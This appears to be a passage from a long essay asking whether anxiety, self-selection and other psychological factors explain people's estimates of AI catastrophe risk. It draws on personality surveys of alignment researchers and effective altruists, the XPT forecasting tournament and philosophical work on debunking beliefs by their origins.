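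Natural events whose outcomes are uncertain but will soon be known may work better, such as whether a magnitude 8 earthquake will strike within a year. Invented hazards like the cracked dam may also work better, since they are uncertain and no one has private knowledge about them.

Researchers should make this choice before they see the data. Bots and colleagues suggest ranking the controls in advance by how likely they are to meet the assumptions, because controls may give conflicting results and averaging them can hide the conflict. In a review they cite of 184 papers that used negative controls, only 4.3% explained why the control should share its biases with the variable of interest.

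### Comparing groups

The method is more useful for comparing groups than for correcting one person's estimate, partly because random errors largely cancel out in a group's average. Checking whether a bias exists is also easier than calculating its size.

In the XPT, the choice of control hazard can greatly change the adjustment. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by 2.1 log-odds units on extinction from AI. They hardly differed on extinction from natural causes, so an adjustment based on natural hazards such as asteroids would leave the AI gap almost unchanged. On nuclear war, the gap between nuclear experts and superforecasters was 2.0 units. If each unit on nuclear war corresponded to half a unit on AI (an invented slope), using nuclear war as the control would remove nearly half of the AI gap.

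Natural causes are the better control for the reasons in the table, but they can't rule out a disposition that affects estimates only for hazards involving people, or only for hazards where the main evidence is a long argument.

Noise in the control score also makes the adjustment too small when groups differ in disposition. The noise flattens the regression line, so if half of the variance in scores within each group is noise, the adjustment removes only about half of the gap that disposition created. A sceptic could reasonably attribute the remaining gap to disposition too.

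### Correcting one person

The 7% figure for Clara is an average over people with her control score, and she may be quite unlike them. Suppose that every other assumption holds, that the group's average p(doom), taken in log-odds, corresponds to 5%, and that disposition accounts for half of the variance in control scores. If everything follows bell curves, a 95% range for Clara's p(doom) without the effect of disposition runs from about 2% to 22%, which includes her original answer of 20%.

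It would therefore be a mistake to tell Clara that her "real" p(doom) is 7%. The adjusted figure is also not a better estimate of AI risk, because removing the effect of her disposition adds no knowledge, and her reading of the evidence may be wrong.

A more modest use of her answers is to check whether her view of AI stands out from her other views. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues did something similar in epidemiology. They estimated the effects of dozens of drugs that should have had no effect on an outcome, then judged new results against the spread of those estimates instead of against zero.

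Clara's p(doom) is about 1.6 log-odds units above the group's average. Suppose she also answers questions about 40 control hazards, and her answers average 0.9 units above the group's, with a standard deviation of 1.2. About three in ten of her control answers would then be at least as far above the group's as her answer on AI is, so she doesn't seem to regard AI as a special case. If the standard deviation were only 0.2, her answer on AI would be far outside her usual range. The explanation would then have to be something particular to AI, such as evidence, a frightening film or a friend at an AI company.

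### Testing the adjustment

A study could test the method in two ways that don't require waiting to see whether AI kills everyone.

An experiment could test whether evidence about AI affects people's estimates for the control hazards, which it should not. Researchers would randomly assign half of the participants to a briefing on AI risk and the other half to a briefing on the history of bridges. Everyone would then estimate the probabilities of AI catastrophe and of all the candidate controls. If the AI briefing raised estimates for pandemics but not for asteroids, pandemics would be an unsuitable control. With about 400 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. A briefing might also frighten people and so raise all their estimates for an hour or two. Researchers could ask again a few weeks later to see whether the increase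 had lasted.

The adjustment could also be tested for accuracy. Participants would forecast around 40 unrelated misfortunes that could happen within a year, such as a deadly earthquake in a given region or the collapse of a major bridge. Researchers would use each event in turn as a stand-in for AI, adjust everyone's forecast of it using their forecasts of the others, and wait for the results. If the adjusted forecasts were no more accurate than the originals, there would be little reason to trust the same adjustment for AI.

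The events should have probabilities of roughly 5% to 50%. If they were one-in-a-million events, almost none would happen, so the results couldn't distinguish a good adjustment from a bad one. This range makes the test less relevant to people whose p(doom) is tiny, though it includes Clara's 20%.

Forecasts often become more accurate when they move towards the group's average, whatever the reason for moving them. The adjustment moves many high forecasts in that direction, so it might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to disposition. The researchers would need to compare it with a method that moves every forecast part of the way to the average and ignores control scores. Unless the adjustment were more accurate than that method, asking people about earthquakes and bridges would have added nothing.

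## Who joins AI safety and rationalist communities

If anxious people find arguments about AI catastrophe more gripping than calm people do, they will be more likely to read about the subject, make friends who discuss it and end up working on it. AI safety researchers would then give higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe in surveys than other people who understand the arguments equally well, even if no researcher reasoned badly.

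Three overlapping communities have discussed human extinction from AI for years. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Effective altruists (EAs) try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Rationalists try to reason better, and gather around the forum LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex. Surveys of all three groups have covered personality or mental health, but few had a suitable comparison group.

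### How joining can create a pattern

Suppose anxiety and interest in technology are unrelated among the public. Each person has a score on each, measured in standard deviations above or below average, and joins an AI safety group if the scores add up to more than 2. A calm person then needs to be fascinated by technology to join, while a very anxious person needs only a mild interest.

About 8% of the public would join. Suppose also that, among the public, stated log-odds of an AI catastrophe correlate at 0.1 with anxiety and 0.2 with interest in technology.

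| | Public | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Average anxiety | 0 | 1.3 |
| Average interest in technology | 0 | 1.3 |
| Correlation between anxiety and interest | 0 | −0.73 |
| Correlation between anxiety and stated log-odds | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The strong negative correlation between anxiety and interest in technology among members comes entirely from the rule for joining. A member who isn't anxious must be very interested in technology, or they wouldn't be a member. Someone who met only members might wrongly conclude that an interest in technology makes people less anxious.

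The last row is more of a problem for research on p(doom). In this example, anxious people give higher estimates than calm people, but anxious members give slightly lower estimates than calm members because they tend to be less interested in technology. A survey of members alone would therefore miss the effect of anxiety, or even show it in the wrong direction.

Selection this severe still wouldn't raise the average estimate much. In the hypothetical group used earlier, the members' extra anxiety would raise the average estimate from 5% to about 6%. If anxiety correlated with log-odds at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the average would rise to about 10%. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25%.

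Selection by belief has a much larger effect than selection by temperament. If everyone in the same hypothetical group with a p(doom) above 20% joined, and nobody else did, about 22% of the group would join. Their average p(doom) would be 44%, whatever their temperaments.

### Are alignment researchers more neurotic?

The best evidence that people in AI safety are more neurotic than average comes from a survey by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report on about 125 alignment researchers, 18% of whom were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. The respondents scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion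 may be part of what interests people in AI safety.

AE Studio recruited almost all the alignment researchers in its survey through a post on LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. A bigger problem is the comparison group, because the general population's scores came from the paper that validated the personality test. The comparison sample in AE Studio's similar survey of effective altruists seems to have come entirely from Brazil, according to *EA survey personality traits in the EA community*, by Willem Sleegers and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The alignment survey probably used the same sample, so some of the gap in neuroticism may be a difference between Brazilians and the mostly young men who post on LessWrong.

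Sleegers and Moss made a more careful comparison, between EAs and other people of the same age and sex. They used the 2018 EA Survey, in which about 1,500 people answered the personality questions. The survey measured neuroticism by how well "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable" described respondents. Male EAs were less neurotic than other men, by 0.39 standard deviations at ages 21 to 30 and 0.37 at ages 31 to 40. Sleegers and Moss list no such difference for women. Moss notes that people had often predicted the opposite.

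The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because many EAs have nothing to do with AI, and the alignment researchers could be an anxious minority. If so, neurotic EAs should favour work against AI risk more than other EAs do. Sleegers and Moss tested something close to this by comparing the priority people gave to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other existential risks with the priority they gave to global poverty and mental health. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that neuroticism did not predict a preference for either set of causes. People less inclined to take others' perspectives gave slightly more priority to existential risks.

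However, this analysis covers only people who had already joined the movement, so it could miss an effect of neuroticism, as a survey of members does in the invented example. Elizabeth E. (2020) also looked for such links in *Correlations between cause prioritization and the big five personality traits*, but later added that the claims concerned small groups and, though true, were only "trivially so".

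### A better case for openness

Openness has somewhat better support than neuroticism. It had the second-largest gap in the alignment survey and was the highest of the five traits among EAs, at 5.48 out of 7. But that score wouldn't distinguish EAs if most people describe themselves as open to new experiences, and Sleegers and Moss don't list openness among the differences between EAs and the public.

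A narrower trait, "need for cognition", distinguishes EAs more clearly. It means enjoying difficult thinking for its own sake, and EAs scored well above American and British samples on it. Sleegers and Moss think the large share of men among EAs explains some of this difference but probably not all of it. Berg and colleagues similarly suspect that alignment researchers stand out more for their interest in ideas than for the interest in art and beauty that openness also includes.

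People who enjoy abstract arguments are plausibly drawn to communities that often discuss them. It is less clear that this trait should raise p(doom), since people who enjoy long arguments may also enjoy finding flaws in them. In the attitude surveys described earlier, people high in openness tended to view AI more favourably than others did.

Temperament and values seem to be related to alignment researchers' opinions. Berg and colleagues trained a simple machine-learning model on researchers' questionnaire scores, and it predicted their views on several questions better than chance. How much researchers valued liberty best predicted whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and their self-control best predicted whether they thought research into controlling AI was promising. Anxiety isn't among the predictors Berg and colleagues give as examples.

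### Mental health surveys

Some surveys seem to show that these communities have very poor mental health. In *EA Mental Health Survey results and analysis*, 45% of the 303 people who answered a 2018 questionnaire had a diagnosis of at least one mental disorder, and 71% either had a diagnosis or suspected that they should have one. In the countries where most effective altruists live, at most about 25% of people have a mental disorder.

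People with mental health problems have more reason than others to fill in a questionnaire about mental health, so the survey can't show whether the movement attracts such people or whether they were just more likely to respond. The respondents also differed from those in the main EA survey, with about 12% describing their gender as something other than male or female or declining to give it, compared with 4%. The comparison with national rates may also be unfair, because those usually count people who are ill in a given year, while the questionnaire counted anyone who had ever received a diagnosis.

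Later EA surveys are no better for this purpose. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* reports that 66% of respondents wanted support with anxiety, but the organisers were looking for people who were already struggling and excluded four who said they weren't. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* reports that over a quarter of its roughly 190 respondents had been diagnosed with a depressive disorder, an anxiety disorder or ADHD, but they had also chosen to answer a survey about mental health.

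The Slate Star Codex reader surveys avoid much of this problem because they cover many subjects. *Mental Health in the EA Community using SSC's 2019 Survey* compares readers who considered themselves EAs with readers who didn't. Among the 959 EAs, 32.7% reported a diagnosed condition, compared with 28.5% of the 4,158 others. The difference was statistically significant, but EA identification explained only about 0.2% of the variance in diagnosis. In the 2020 survey, the difference was not significant.

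EAs seem to have about the same mental health as other readers of Slate Star Codex. They may still differ from the public, since a psychiatrist writes the blog and many readers may come for that reason. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* found higher rates of autism, ADHD and depression among rationalists than in the general population. Anxiety was not among them, and the general population rates came from Wikipedia.

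The general population may be the wrong comparison, because these communities contain many young graduates with demanding intellectual jobs. *Graduate Student Mental Health* (Bolotnyy, Basilico and Barreira, 2021) surveyed doctoral students at eight leading American economics departments. Of those who responded, 24.8% had moderate or severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, more than twice the population average. Fewer than half of the students responded, and the survey measured symptoms rather than diagnoses. Still, if a quarter of economics students have these symptoms, a similar figure among AI safety researchers would not be a sign that anxiety had drawn them to the subject.

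### Who took part in the XPT

Recruitment may also have affected the results of the XPT, in which experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

Attending a meetup doesn't make someone an EA, and the comments don't show whether the attenders gave higher estimates than other experts. But the figure is large enough to matter. In the worst case, where every attender's estimate was above the experts' median, that median would be at the 86th percentile among the experts who had never attended a meetup.

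The tournament's results on nuclear war count against the idea that experts simply brought EA opinions with them. In *The Precipice*, a book many EAs have read, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 10% from AI and only 0.1% from nuclear war. Experts who had borrowed these views should have given low estimates for nuclear war, but the nuclear experts' median for extinction alone was 0.55%, over five times Ord's figure for a broader set of disasters. General fearfulness doesn't fit the results well either, because the experts and superforecasters agreed closely on the risk of extinction from natural causes.

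Dropout may have changed the groups further, since 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Openness might also drive belief in extinction this century, and the experts who joined may have been unusually open, since joining was arguably a much stranger decision for them than for superforecasters, who already forecast as a hobby or a job. One way to test this would be to recruit a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects and are just as busy as the experts. But academics who agreed to debate extinction with strangers for four months would probably be unusually open as well.

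People also had more ordinary reasons for staying or losing interest. One participant who kept going mentions a commitment they had made, a wish to see more forecasting in the world, and being paid. Another engaged less than planned because everything took longer than expected. These accounts suggest that conscientiousness and spare time, which have no obvious connection with p(doom), affected who remained.

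### People who found the arguments convincing

Many people probably work on AI safety because they heard the arguments and believed them, as they say themselves. If so, a high average p(doom) among them is to be expected, since people who believe the arguments are more likely to join the field, just as people who believe in God are more likely to become priests.

The average catastrophe probability given by AI safety researchers is a poor summary of what informed people think. People who read the arguments carefully and find them weak usually work on something else, so surveys of AI safety researchers leave them out. This is true whether the arguments are good or bad.

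Survey methods can add to the problem. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports estimates from people working at AI safety organisations. One commenter finds the estimates puzzlingly high compared with those in similar surveys and suspects that people with high estimates were overrepresented. Another possibility raised in the comments is that respondents knew the survey's author had a high p(doom) and wanted to seem to agree.

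Surveys of AI researchers should be less affected by this, because the organisers invite people who have published at major conferences, whatever they think about extinction. Still, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers worry a survey of 2,778 of their colleagues was biased towards alarm, and notes that AI Impacts, which ran it, had received money from funders who promote effective altruism. Funders' views might influence the wording of the questions, but they can't determine who publishes machine learning papers. The greater risk is that worried researchers are more likely to accept the invitation.

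Researchers could also use the study of computer science students suggested earlier to test whether people go into AI safety because of their beliefs or their temperament, if they tracked which students went on to work in the field. If those students had ended the course with higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe than the others but had been no more anxious at the start, belief would be the better explanation.

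### Anxiety from the work

If working on AI risk makes people anxious, a survey could find high anxiety among AI safety researchers even if they were no more anxious than other people when they joined the field.

The 2018 mental health survey found no sign that the most involved EAs were the most troubled, as we would expect them to be if involvement caused anxiety. *EA Mental Health Survey results and analysis* describes 20 analyses of whether more involved EAs had more disorders. In 17 of them, the more involved people had slightly better mental health, but none of the 20 results was statistically significant. All 20 analyses used the same 303 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the 2018 EA Survey, people who volunteered for more than five hours a week were, if anything, slightly less neurotic than other EAs.

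Few respondents to the 2021 survey said they could use support with fears about the end of the world. While 49% chose burnout, no more than about 2% wrote in "existential dread". More might have chosen it if it had been on the list.

These results could be misleading if the people most upset by the work quit. A community could then make many of its members anxious and still look healthy in surveys. The bias may run in the opposite direction among the economics students. Bolotnyy and colleagues found moderate or severe symptoms in 36.7% of students in their sixth year or later, either because a long doctorate wears people down or because struggling students take longer to finish.

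A commenter on Sleegers and Moss's post compares EAs to air-traffic controllers, who have stressful jobs but may be calmer than average because anxious people choose other careers or fail the psychological tests. The commenter thinks EA may also put off anxious people, because many of its jobs depend on short-term grants and it encourages risk-taking. In *Scrupulosity*, a discussion of a 2019 talk, one member takes the opposite view, that EA selects for scrupulous people, who worry excessively about doing wrong. They also think that bringing these people together concentrates the tendency.

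AI might also change what already anxious people worry about but not how much they worry. The analysis of the 2018 mental health survey suggests that people prone to obsessive worry would be worrying about climate change, politics or whether anyone could love them if they had never heard of existential risk. Moss says settling the question would require measuring people's personalities over several years and tracking who leaves.

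### Optimists select themselves too

People who expect AI to go well also choose jobs and social circles that fit that view. Starting an AI company takes a lot of confidence that the product will work and that it will make the world better. Someone who puts p(doom) at 50% is less likely to apply for a job at one, and may leave if they come to that view later, as Coxon left Anthropic. Each such resignation lowers the average estimate among those who stay. The sorting is far from complete, since Hubinger and Nanda both put the risk of extinction at 10% or more while working at leading laboratories.

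Nobody seems to have published a comparison of optimism among AI company staff and AI safety researchers. But Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers how far they agreed with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist", and the leaders of alignment organisations included a cluster of extremely optimistic people. The sample had only about 20 leaders, and anxious people may be less willing to run any organisation. Still, if the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 are similar, general pessimism is a poor explanation for their high estimates of catastrophe risk.

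Alignment researchers also overestimate one another's pessimism. They were more hopeful about making significant progress before human-level AI arrives than they expected their colleagues to be.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-run questions, where expecting little change is usually right. This habit may have made their AI forecasts worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that XPT participants underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters did so most. That doesn't mean their extinction estimates are too low, but it is a reason not to treat superforecasters as a neutral baseline for judging everyone else's temperament.

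## Does explaining a belief psychologically count against it?

Learning that someone's p(doom) comes partly from anxiety can be a good reason to rely on it less, but it isn't a reason to think that AI is safe. Similarly, learning that someone's low figure comes from a cheerful temperament or a large shareholding isn't a reason to think that AI is dangerous.

People use psychological explanations against both sides. An online essay, *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, connects extreme fears of AI with obsessive-compulsive disorder, paranoid personality disorder and bipolar mania. It concludes that such fears "may reveal more about human psychology than about AI itself". In contrast, the term "AI pessimism aversion", mentioned earlier, classes some hopefulness about AI as a bias. The novelist Upton Sinclair complained that a man struggles to understand something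 if his salary depends on not understanding it, and this older argument applies well to AI companies.

The essay on paranoia offers no measurements of anyone's mental health. It separately argues that many earlier fears about technology proved overblown, and whether that argument is right doesn't depend on pessimists' psychology. A commenter responds to the argument itself, pointing out that Roman and Mayan civilisation did collapse, though a collapse is much less severe than extinction.

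### From "anxious" to "wrong"

Spelled out, the argument against an anxious pessimist runs like this:

1. Anxiety causes her high estimate.
2. Anxiety doesn't track AI risk, so she would be just as anxious if AI were harmless.
3. Therefore her estimate is unjustified, or even false.

The first premise is hard to establish for any one person. Trait anxiety seems to explain about 1% of the variance in how people rate public hazards, and many calm people have a high p(doom) too. The word "causes" is also vague, because anxiety may have raised her figure to 20% from 17% or from 1%. The argument is much weaker if she would have said 17% without it.

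The second premise is plausible for trait anxiety, which she probably had before she heard of AI risk. It is false for anxiety that began when she read the evidence, because reassuring evidence would not have made her anxious.

Even if both premises are true, it doesn't follow that she is wrong about AI. A man may turn back every morning to check that he has switched off the stove. His anxiety explains why he thinks the stove is on, but doesn't affect whether it is. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*.

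C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a common form of this mistake, which is to assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he became so silly. In a passage reproduced by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis writes that "you must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". Someone has to work through a calculation to find out whether it is correct. If it is wrong, psychology may help to explain the error. A comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis as also complaining that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

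Lewis's advice is harder to follow for p(doom), because nobody has a calculation that others can simply check. If such figures are gut feelings, as Hinton says, their origins may matter more than the origins of a calculation would.

### When the origin of a belief matters

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen's own belief in the distinction seemed to depend on his choice of university, which had nothing to do with whether the distinction was sound.

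Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when a discovery like Cohen's should make someone less confident. Such discoveries can't always be a reason for less confidence, because upbringing, schooling and temperament have influenced nearly everything people believe. Temperament influences calm optimists as well as anxious pessimists, and calmness doesn't track AI risk any better than anxiety does. If such an influence were enough to make an estimate unjustified, nobody's p(doom) would be justified.

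Roger White argued in 2010 that disagreement is what should trouble Cohen, since intelligent people with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion. On this view, a forecaster who already knows that careful people disagree with her learns nothing more from her anxiety test score. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but everybody would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Similarly, if nearly all humans are too calm about dangers they have never experienced, their agreement should not reassure them.

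Elga (2008) argues in *Lucky to be rational* that whether a psychological influence counts against a belief depends on whether it may have made people break their own standards of reasoning. He describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs reasoning without making people feel unwell, so she should lose confidence in her calculation, even if it is correct. A forecaster is in the same position if she believes that unease isn't evidence but may have let it raise her probability estimate.

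Temperament might instead shape the standards themselves. Suppose it leads one forecaster to take worst cases very seriously and another to distrust any argument with many steps. Suppose also that each follows their own standard perfectly. Elga thinks neither has to become less confident. One of them must have the wrong standard, but everyone faces the possibility of having wrong standards on every subject, and learning about temperament's influence only makes that possibility more vivid.

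Elga expects readers to balk at this. In a reply to him, Schechter gives the natural objection that a belief influenced by an irrelevant factor doesn't reflect the evidence alone, so people ought to hold it less strongly. Elga's defence uses invented twins, Jill and Jack. When they were infants, their parents tossed a coin and, based on the result, gave Jill a drug that makes arguments for God more persuasive and Jack one with the opposite effect. If people could never reasonably trust a way of judging that came from a coin toss, no reasonable person could ever learn that theirs had. Jill clearly could learn it, for instance by watching a video of the toss.

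Vavova is stricter. In one of her examples, a woman reads data on pet therapy and finds them convincing. The experimenters then tell her that they used subliminal images to prime half the participants to find the data convincing. She can't reasonably reply that the therapy obviously works and that she must therefore have been in the other half. The experimenters might conceivably have been primed too, but there is a 50% chance that she was.

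Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and their arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. She doesn't ask them to prove first that they are reliable, because nobody could do that for all their beliefs at once. A critic therefore has to give some reason to think that anxiety has misled a pessimist, who needn't prove that it hasn't affected her.

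This seems the better approach for p(doom), since psychologists have at least some independent evidence about how anxiety affects estimates. That evidence supports only a small revision. In the invented group used earlier, a correlation of 0.1 means that one standard deviation of extra anxiety goes with an estimate 0.2 higher in log-odds. Someone that anxious who says 20% might revise it down to 17%, and someone equally far below average anxiety who says 1% might revise it up to 1.2%. Even these changes assume that anxiety causes the difference and that people of average anxiety are right, and nobody has shown either.

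Philosophers disagree about how much learning a belief's origin should count against it without further evidence. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that it can make a belief less justified, for example when a theist learns that her faith is due to her upbringing. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, examines "gray cases", in which the discovery is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. It may still be a reason to recheck the belief. An anxious forecaster could redo her estimate in a calmer week or ask a cheerful colleague to look for its weakest step.

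### Arguments and bare numbers

Suppose an anxious researcher argues that companies will put AI systems in charge of power grids, that nobody can yet verify what those systems are trying to do, and that some of them will therefore cause disasters. A listener can check each step of the argument, and the researcher's anxiety has no bearing on whether those steps are correct.

However, her temperament may have affected which facts she thought of. A listener who knows she worries a lot has some reason to look for reassuring facts she left out. Similarly, a very calm researcher may have left out alarming ones.

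If someone says only "40%", there is no reasoning to examine. The number is testimony, like a witness's report that a car was red, and its value as evidence depends on how reliable that person's judgment is.

Suppose the listener initially gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* of a high estimate is how many times more likely the speaker is to give it if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. To update, the listener multiplies the odds by this ratio.

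A speaker who tracks the evidence might give a high estimate 80% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 40% of the time if it isn't. Hearing a high estimate from this speaker doubles the listener's odds, from 1 to 9 (10%) to 2 to 9 (18%). A speaker who nearly always gives a high estimate might do so 90% of the time if a catastrophe is coming and 80% of the time if it isn't. That estimate multiplies the odds by only 1.125, which raises the listener's probability from 10% to 11%.

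| Speaker | Says "high" if a catastrophe is coming | Says "high" if it isn't | Listener's probability after "high" | Listener's probability after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the evidence | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Nearly always says "high" | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Nearly always says "low" | 20% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

A listener who mistakes a habitual worrier for someone who tracks the evidence will raise their estimate to 18%, and should lower it to 11% when they discover the mistake. A speaker who says "high" regardless of the evidence has a ratio of 1 and leaves the listener at 10%, their estimate before anyone spoke. Discounting what the speaker says can't take the listener below that. "She only says that because she's anxious" may be a reason to ignore her, but it isn't a reason to feel safer than if she had kept quiet.

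A high estimate should make the listener less worried only if the speaker is more likely to give one when AI is safe. For example, a company might advertise the dangers of its models only when the models were disappointing. Egan and Elga (2005) make a similar distinction for people who doubt their own abilities in *I can't believe I'm stupid*. An unreliable faculty tracks the truth poorly, so people should hold the beliefs it produces less firmly. If they think the faculty is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to produce false beliefs, they can only suspend judgement. Anxiety could make a person's estimates unreliable, but there is no evidence that it makes them anti-reliable.

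A low estimate from a habitual worrier is informative, and so is a high one from a habitual optimist. The optimist's high estimate moves a listener as much as the same estimate from someone who tracks the evidence. If employees of AI companies usually play down the danger, the estimates of 10% or more from Hubinger and Nanda deserve extra attention.

Knowing that someone is anxious doesn't show that they would nearly always give a high estimate. In the invented group, 22% of people put p(doom) above 20%. Among people one standard deviation more anxious than average, the share would be 25% if anxiety and the log-odds of p(doom) correlate at 0.1, and 31% if they correlate at 0.3.

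Weak testimony can also add up. Ten habitual worriers who reached high estimates independently would together raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 27%. But their estimates are not independent if they read the same books or entered the field because the same arguments convinced them.

### Accusing other people of bias

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean discounting someone's testimony because of bias. He objects to debunkers who start from their own opinion. They might reason that because AI is safe, something must have distorted the thinking of a well-informed person who disagrees. Anyone could use this reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them, including people who know far more than they do.

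Pointing to something that tends to bias people is more reasonable. Ballantyne borrows an example in which a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and turns out to be Aksel's father. The other listeners can discount his opinion without relying on their own. But they should also consider whether anything offsets the bias, since the father might be a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism.

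The case against an anxious forecaster is weaker than the case against Aksel's father. Parents are well known to favour their children, whereas studies of public hazards have found little or no effect of trait anxiety on judgments of risk. The forecaster may also have habits that offset any effect of her anxiety, such as writing out the reasons for every estimate.

Debunkers may say instead that they are neutral, so the other side must be biased. Ballantyne doubts this too, citing research on the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. People look for bias in others' behaviour but check themselves by introspection, which misses most biases. The blind spot persisted even when experimenters gave people detailed reports of what others had been thinking.

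People also suspect bias in those who disagree with them. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw the US president as more self-interested than supporters did. Optimists who think pessimists are neurotic, and pessimists who think optimists are greedy, could ask themselves whether they would have made the same diagnosis of someone who agreed with them. But they may not be able to tell through introspection, because a bias can keep people from noticing that they have it.

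### Optimism, money and calm

The psychological charge against optimists draws on a large literature. *Unrealistic optimism*, or optimism bias, is the tendency to expect things to turn out better than the evidence suggests. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked American students to compare their own chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely. This looks like a mistake, since the students can't all be luckier than average.

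Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that the same pattern can appear when nobody is biased. Suppose five people in a group of 100 know they have a gene that will give them a certain disease, and the other 95 know they don't. The average risk is 5%. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the five correctly answer +3 and the rest correctly answer −1. The group's average answer is −0.8, so a researcher would report unrealistic optimism. This happens because the scale's range is too narrow to reflect that the five are 95 percentage points above average while the others are only 5 points below.

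The criticism doesn't apply to studies that compare people's predictions with what later happened to them. But studies of how people judge their own prospects may tell us little about p(doom), because personal advantages such as good health wouldn't protect anyone from human extinction. For optimism bias to explain low estimates, people would have to be too hopeful about events that affect everyone, just as anxious people would have to be too fearful about those events for anxiety to explain high estimates.

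A more specific charge is that a belief serves the holder's financial interests. One of Ballantyne's examples is a climate researcher paid by oil companies, and people with shares in an AI company have a similar motive to call AI safe. The essay on paranoia makes the opposite accusation, that safety researchers may exaggerate the danger to attract funding. Both motives justify some caution about probabilities stated without reasons, but neither is evidence about what AI will do.

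The listener can treat low anxiety the same way as high anxiety. If a man is so calm that he nearly always gives low estimates, another low estimate from him should lower the listener's own estimate only from 10% to 9%. Critics who would discount a worrier's 40% but accept this man's 0.1% without adjustment are assuming that calm does not bias estimates, and they have not shown that calm people judge AI better.

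### Are gloomy people more realistic?

Pessimists sometimes have a flattering psychological explanation of their own, *depressive realism*, the idea that depressed people see the world more accurately than others. It comes from a 1979 study in which Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. Students with symptoms of depression judged fairly accurately, while the others sometimes thought they had control when they had none.

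The idea that people with major depression have fewer illusions about themselves became popular, and Ballantyne repeats a version of it. The evidence for it has since weakened considerably. In 2012, Michael Moore and David Fresco reviewed 75 studies and found an average difference of only 0.07 standard deviations, with depressed people also erring on the optimistic side. In 2022, Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues published a preregistered study in which 246 online workers and 134 students did a similar task with modern measures. The study found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression had less of an illusion of control or were less overconfident.

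A successful replication wouldn't have helped the case for AI pessimism much. Judging one's control over a light is very different from estimating the chance that AI kills everyone, and someone can have a high p(doom) without being depressed.

### Who has been right so far?

Track records are evidence about people's judgement that doesn't depend on guessing their motives. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared XPT participants' 2022 forecasts of AI progress with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on three standard language-model tests, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

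| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. Together they favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of between two and four, roughly what each result gives alone. This is more reasonable than the factor of about 65 obtained by multiplying the ratios, which assumes the results are independent.

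The experts did worse than the superforecasters at predicting climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 tonnes from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. The experts seem to have expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

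Expecting little change usually worked well. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended existing trends.

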